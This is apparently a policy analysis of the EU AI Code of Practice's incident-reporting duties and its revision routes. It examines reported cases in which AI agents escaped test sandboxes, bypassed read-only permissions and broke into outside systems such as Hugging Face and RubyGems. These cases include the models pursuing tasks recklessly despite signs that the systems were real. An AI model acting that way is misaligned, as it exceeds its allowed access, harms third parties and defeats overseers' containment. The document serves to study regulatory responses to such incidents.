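The Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which notifying the authorities doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. The firm is unsure whether the principle will hold in practice.

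The hardest part is deciding which incidents count as serious. The AI Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The chapter also mentions cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not, but the chapter's glossary gives priority to the Act's definition if the two conflict. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding.

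A company could therefore argue that a break-in with no serious further damage is not a serious incident. A signatory would find this awkward to argue, since it accepted a five-day deadline for such breaches when it signed. The argument might still protect it from a fine, because the Commission can fine it only for infringing the Act.

### Incidents in which containment failed

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the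 market, OpenAI can't easily argue that the Act's testing exemption covers the whole incident.

OpenAI notified the AI Office, published a technical report and allowed METR to investigate. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI learned of its models' role by 21 July, the initial report was due by 26 July. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the incident but does not give the date, so it is unclear whether the company met the deadline.

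Fischer and Presta, unlike Bastians and Herbosch, doubt that OpenAI had to report the attack, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI did report it, which was the safer course under either reading.

The sandbox was one of OpenAI's security mitigations, and it failed. Its failure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke Commitment 6, which requires appropriate rather than perfect protection. Whether it did depends on what OpenAI knew about the weaknesses of its test environment and how it had justified the risk. A serious incident can also oblige a signatory to revise its Model Report, and only OpenAI and the AI Office know whether that happened.

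According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting, the AI Office was later dissatisfied with documents that OpenAI had provided voluntarily. This doesn't show that OpenAI's formal incident report lacked anything Commitment 9 requires.

Anthropic's account of its own models' break-ins, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four incidents. According to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. On this account, both the test environment and the models' training were inadequate. A misconfiguration is also harder to excuse than an unforeseen escape, because checking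 a test's internet connection is a basic precaution.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The delay is not in itself a breach of Commitment 9, which sets deadlines for telling the authorities but not the public, though critics can fairly call it poor transparency.

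Public accounts do not make clear whether Anthropic or Google filed a formal incident report with the AI Office. Anthropic's voluntary documents show that it cooperated, but they may not be the report that Commitment 9 describes.

### Incidents with an unclear duty to report

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a wiki that German software developers used, apparently to collect tips about the program they were running under. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the agents had permission only to read the site and bypassed the restrictions to post.

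Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from the company, and The Next Web took this as confirmation that the report concerned the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's statement probably deserves more weight, since the Commission would have received any report. Euractiv may have been relying on its earlier coverage, or OpenAI may have filed something less than a formal serious-incident report.

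It is doubtful that OpenAI had a duty to report in this case. The Next Web notes that nobody has shown the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and that it is unclear which obligation OpenAI was reporting under. Without a concrete harm, none of the deadlines in Commitment 9 clearly applies, although thousands of agents ignoring their instructions is surely relevant to loss of control, one of the four mandatory risks.

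In the other May incident, which did more visible damage, OpenAI's agents infiltrated RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Ruby Central, which runs the site, said it accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted more than 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). Independent security researchers made OpenAI's role public on 11 September. They alleged that the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

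OpenAI gives a much milder account, saying that its agents used the site to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not submitted a formal report.

Whether OpenAI had to report the disruption depends on whether it was serious enough, whether the agents used any model already on the market, and when OpenAI learned of their role. Outsiders can't yet settle any of these points. Euractiv infers from the lack of a report that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, since the company did report the more damaging Hugging Face attack.

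### Evidence of a broken commitment

Public evidence doesn't yet prove that any signatory broke its reporting commitment. The RubyGems incident is the closest case. OpenAI had confirmed its agents' involvement by 12 September, so a five-day deadline would have expired by 17 September, the day before Euractiv published its article. If the incident was a reportable cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had probably missed the deadline, and if it had known since May, it was months late.

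The date OpenAI learned of the May incidents also matters for the Hugging Face case. A signatory must reassess its Framework if an incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. If OpenAI knew before July that its agents had misused two outside websites, it had good reason to re-examine its containment, and failing to do so would make the later break-in look like a failure of process as well as of a sandbox. If it found out only afterwards, the problem would lie in its monitoring. In September OpenAI told the news agency AFP that it was still investigating how its agents had behaved during training.

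A separate case in Australia shows that a company can delay a report without meaning to hide anything. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Commitment 9 addresses this problem by allowing the initial report to be incomplete.

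On 16 September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for faster incident reporting and disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions. Faster reporting should help with delays like the one in Australia, but it won't resolve the disagreement over RubyGems unless OpenAI and the AI Office agree which incidents are serious enough to report.

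## How the chapter can be revised

The rules can keep up with the technology in three ways. Signatories must update their own documents as models and safety methods improve, the AI Office can develop its reading of the existing text, and the Code itself can be changed, which is the slowest of the three. The AI Office can settle a disagreement like the one over RubyGems without a new Code, by issuing guidance on which incidents count as serious.

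### Signatories' own documents

Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework. The chapter's glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best at the time. A signatory that only copies its competitors therefore falls short of the state of the art. If a university group publishes a clearly better test for dangerous capabilities, that test may set the standard before any company uses it.

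The definition does not specify who decides when a method has reached the forefront. In practice the signatory decides first, and it must be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks.

Measure 1.3 sets the timetable for the Framework. A signatory must assess it every 12 months, counting from the day it places the model on the market. The assessment must come sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its Framework, or its adherence to it, is or will be materially undermined. The chapter gives three examples:

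- the company is about to change how it develops models, in a way that could make the risk of at least one model unacceptable;
- a serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that a risk is unacceptable;
- a model's risks have changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities.

The signatory must look for past lapses and also judge whether its processes suit the models it expects to develop and release over the next 12 months. If they don't, it must update the Framework "without undue delay" and explain the changes in a changelog. It must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it internally.

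Model Reports have a shorter cycle, with signatories required to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of their most capable models on the market. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than a safe reference model.

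Some events require an update regardless of the schedule, including further training, new tools, serious incidents and a material improvement in evaluation methods. A signatory whose tests were adequate in January may therefore have to repeat its assessment in June because researchers have found a better way to test. If a signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment and the update before it releases the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so.

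Signatories must also use their Model Reports to tell the AI Office about developments that affect the wider risk landscape. One of the chapter's examples is a chain of thought that is harder for humans to read. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this in November.

These duties let the rules tighten without negotiation. Their weakness is that each signatory judges whether its own safeguards are still adequate, and has a commercial reason to conclude that they are.

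### Guidance and interpretation

Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter's recitals that companies that sign agree to read it in line with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act. Signatories also agree to read every Measure in light of the chapter's purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code. The Office can therefore use guidance to explain what "appropriate" containment means without asking anyone to sign again, but not to add an eleventh Commitment. The Signatory Taskforce can comment on drafts of the guidance.

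The AI Office can also influence which risks signatories consider. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must take into account relevant information from the Office and the Scientific Panel when they list possible systemic risks. A public warning from the panel could lead every signatory to add a new risk to its list, although each company would still decide whether its own model poses that risk. Formal information requests have a similar effect. Mätzler argues that the first ones reveal what the Office expects of providers.

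The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8, on responsibility within the company, and what providers should prioritise when implementing it. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it (managing it day to day), supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The chapter presumes that a company has done this if:

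1. a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk management;
2. the executives who run activities such as research and product development own the resulting risks;
3. another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work without being responsible for those activities;
4. a further person or body, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the system is adequate.

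The study interprets the Measure through its wording, context and purpose. It also applies the general principles of EU law of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a provision should have practical effect). It compares the Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends implementation priorities for each of the three Measures in Commitment 8 and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

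These methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a large company's head of research also leads its risk monitoring. On the wording alone, separating the two roles is only a condition of the presumption, so the company could try to show that its arrangement works. The context counts against it, because the chapter exempts smaller companies from separating the roles, which suggests that the drafters expected large ones to do so. The purpose also counts against it, because the head of research would be checking his or her own decisions.

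The study isn't binding. The Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, and a research report with recommendations probably doesn't count as the "AI Office guidance" that signatories agreed to follow. The study still matters in practice because the Commission published it and supervises the companies concerned. A signatory that departs from the checklist would be wise to record why.

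### A new version of the Code

Article 56(8) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate, "as appropriate", the Code's review and adaptation. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission and the AI Board must regularly evaluate whether participants are achieving the Code's objectives. The Commission must also assess whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publish its assessment of the Code's adequacy.

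The Commission says on two explanatory web pages, its FAQ on signing and its general questions and answers, that the AI Office "will review the code at least every two years" and may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates. The two-year interval is a public undertaking rather than a legal deadline, and a review needn't lead to a new text.

The Commission does not specify when the two years began. They end on 10 July 2027 if counted from the Code's publication, or on 1 August 2027 if counted from its endorsement. There is no public record that a formal review had begun by early December 2026. When the Commission last updated its general questions and answers, on 20 July 2026, it still described the review as a future task.

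The AI Office has at least begun collecting relevant material. Uuk reports that on 16 November the Office presented the AI Act's Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board discussed a similar overview two days later. Uuk doesn't mention a revision of the Code in his summaries of the two meetings.

The Commission has not said who would draft a new version. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the first, and they worked through three rounds of consultation and 40 workshops. It could appoint experts again or use the streamlined process for a narrower update. The Commission would then assess whether the new text was adequate, taking the Board's opinion into account.

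The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's option to approve a code more formally, through an implementing act (a binding measure that puts EU law into practice). Under the original Article 56(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission could use such an act to give a code "general validity within the Union". According to the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026), this was not strictly necessary, because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The change removes a possible step from the approval of a new version, as well as a tool the Commission might have used to extend the Code to companies that refused to sign.

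A new version wouldn't automatically bind existing signatories. The European Commission says it will share any updates with them for consideration and invite them to sign. In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) also noted that signatories would need to sign updates.

It is less clear what would happen to a company that signed the July 2025 text but not a revised one. The Commission could continue to treat the older text as adequate, or decide that it no longer covered the Act's duties. In the second case, the company would have to demonstrate compliance by other means, as non-signatories do. Signatories have some bargaining power over a revision, because a stricter Code would be much less useful to the AI Office if large developers refused to sign it.

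### Standards and common rules

A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code as the main way to show compliance. European standardisation organisations write such standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which the Code can't give.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found in August that no harmonised standard for GPAI models yet existed. Oliver and colleagues had described the Code as a possible bridge to such a standard, and expected that it might need updates to make the transition gradual. The Code may have to serve this purpose for some time. Late standards were among the reasons the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus's new instruction to request standards concerns those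 systems, not GPAI models.

The Commission can also set common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. These rules would apply to every provider, including Meta, but the Commission would first have to reject a Code that it called adequate in 2025. The Omnibus left this power in place.

### A test case: agents that leave their test environments

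The break-in at Hugging Face shows how differently these routes would work. The chapter's appendix already mentions sandboxes, but as a way to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the developer's systems. An agent can leave its sandbox and attack another company without copying its parameters out, so a signatory could satisfy that item and still have poor containment. The wider duties on loss of control and cyber offence cover the problem but don't specify how to isolate a test.

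The table starts from 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. The timings for guidance, a new Code, common rules and a standard are estimates.

| Route | Possible response | Likely speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories' own documents | Close outside connections, then revise the Framework and Model Reports | Days for a technical fix, weeks for the documents | Each company judges its own safeguards |
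| Information requests | Ask how companies contain their models | About five weeks, since the first requests went out on 24 August | Questions don't set a new rule |
| AI Office guidance | Explain what adequate isolation requires | Months | It can clarify duties but not create them |
| New version of the Code | Add Measures on containing agents | About a year at the first Code's pace, so mid-2027 | Companies must choose to sign it |
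| Common rules | Impose containment rules on all providers | Probably more than a year | The AI Office must first find the Code inadequate |
| Harmonised standard | Set detailed technical requirements | Probably years | Following it remains voluntary |

In the short term, the lesson could spread furthest through the signatories' own duties. An incident involving a "similar model" can trigger an early assessment, so a break-in by OpenAI's agents may oblige Google or Anthropic to re-examine their Frameworks too. The AI Office can ask whether they did so, although the dispute over unreleased models could limit its power to penalise a failure in testing.

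Guidance would be the best next step because, before a revision is ready, it could set the same minimum for isolating agents for all signatories. It has to come faster than the study of Commitment 8, which appeared more than 15 months after the Code.

### How often to revise

Oliver and colleagues argued for rapid updates because AI technology changes quickly, and suggested that some models used in agents might need an additional set of Measures. The Commission also accepts that the Code will need periodic updates, despite its "future-proof" design.

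One argument against an immediate rewrite is that the chapter's lists of capabilities and risk sources already cover many of the problems agents pose, including adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. The organisations behind November's open letter on AI safety emphasised enforcing the existing Code in full. Virkkunen took a similar position in the autumn. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), she cited agents that had escaped their environments and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

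Some of the people who want rapid updates also provide part of the case for stability. Oliver and colleagues wanted Measures specific enough for providers to know how to meet them, but specific Measures go out of date soonest. The Commission promotes the Code as offering "greater predictability" and a lighter administrative burden. Frequent updates would weaken both benefits. They could also leave companies signed up to different versions, which would make supervision harder for a small office.

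A sensible compromise would be to keep the ten Commitments stable and revise the technical appendices more often, with guidance issued between revisions. The appendices contain the details most likely to become outdated, such as how to isolate a model during a test. Signatories would still have to accept each change, but a short change to an appendix should be easier to agree on than a new Code.
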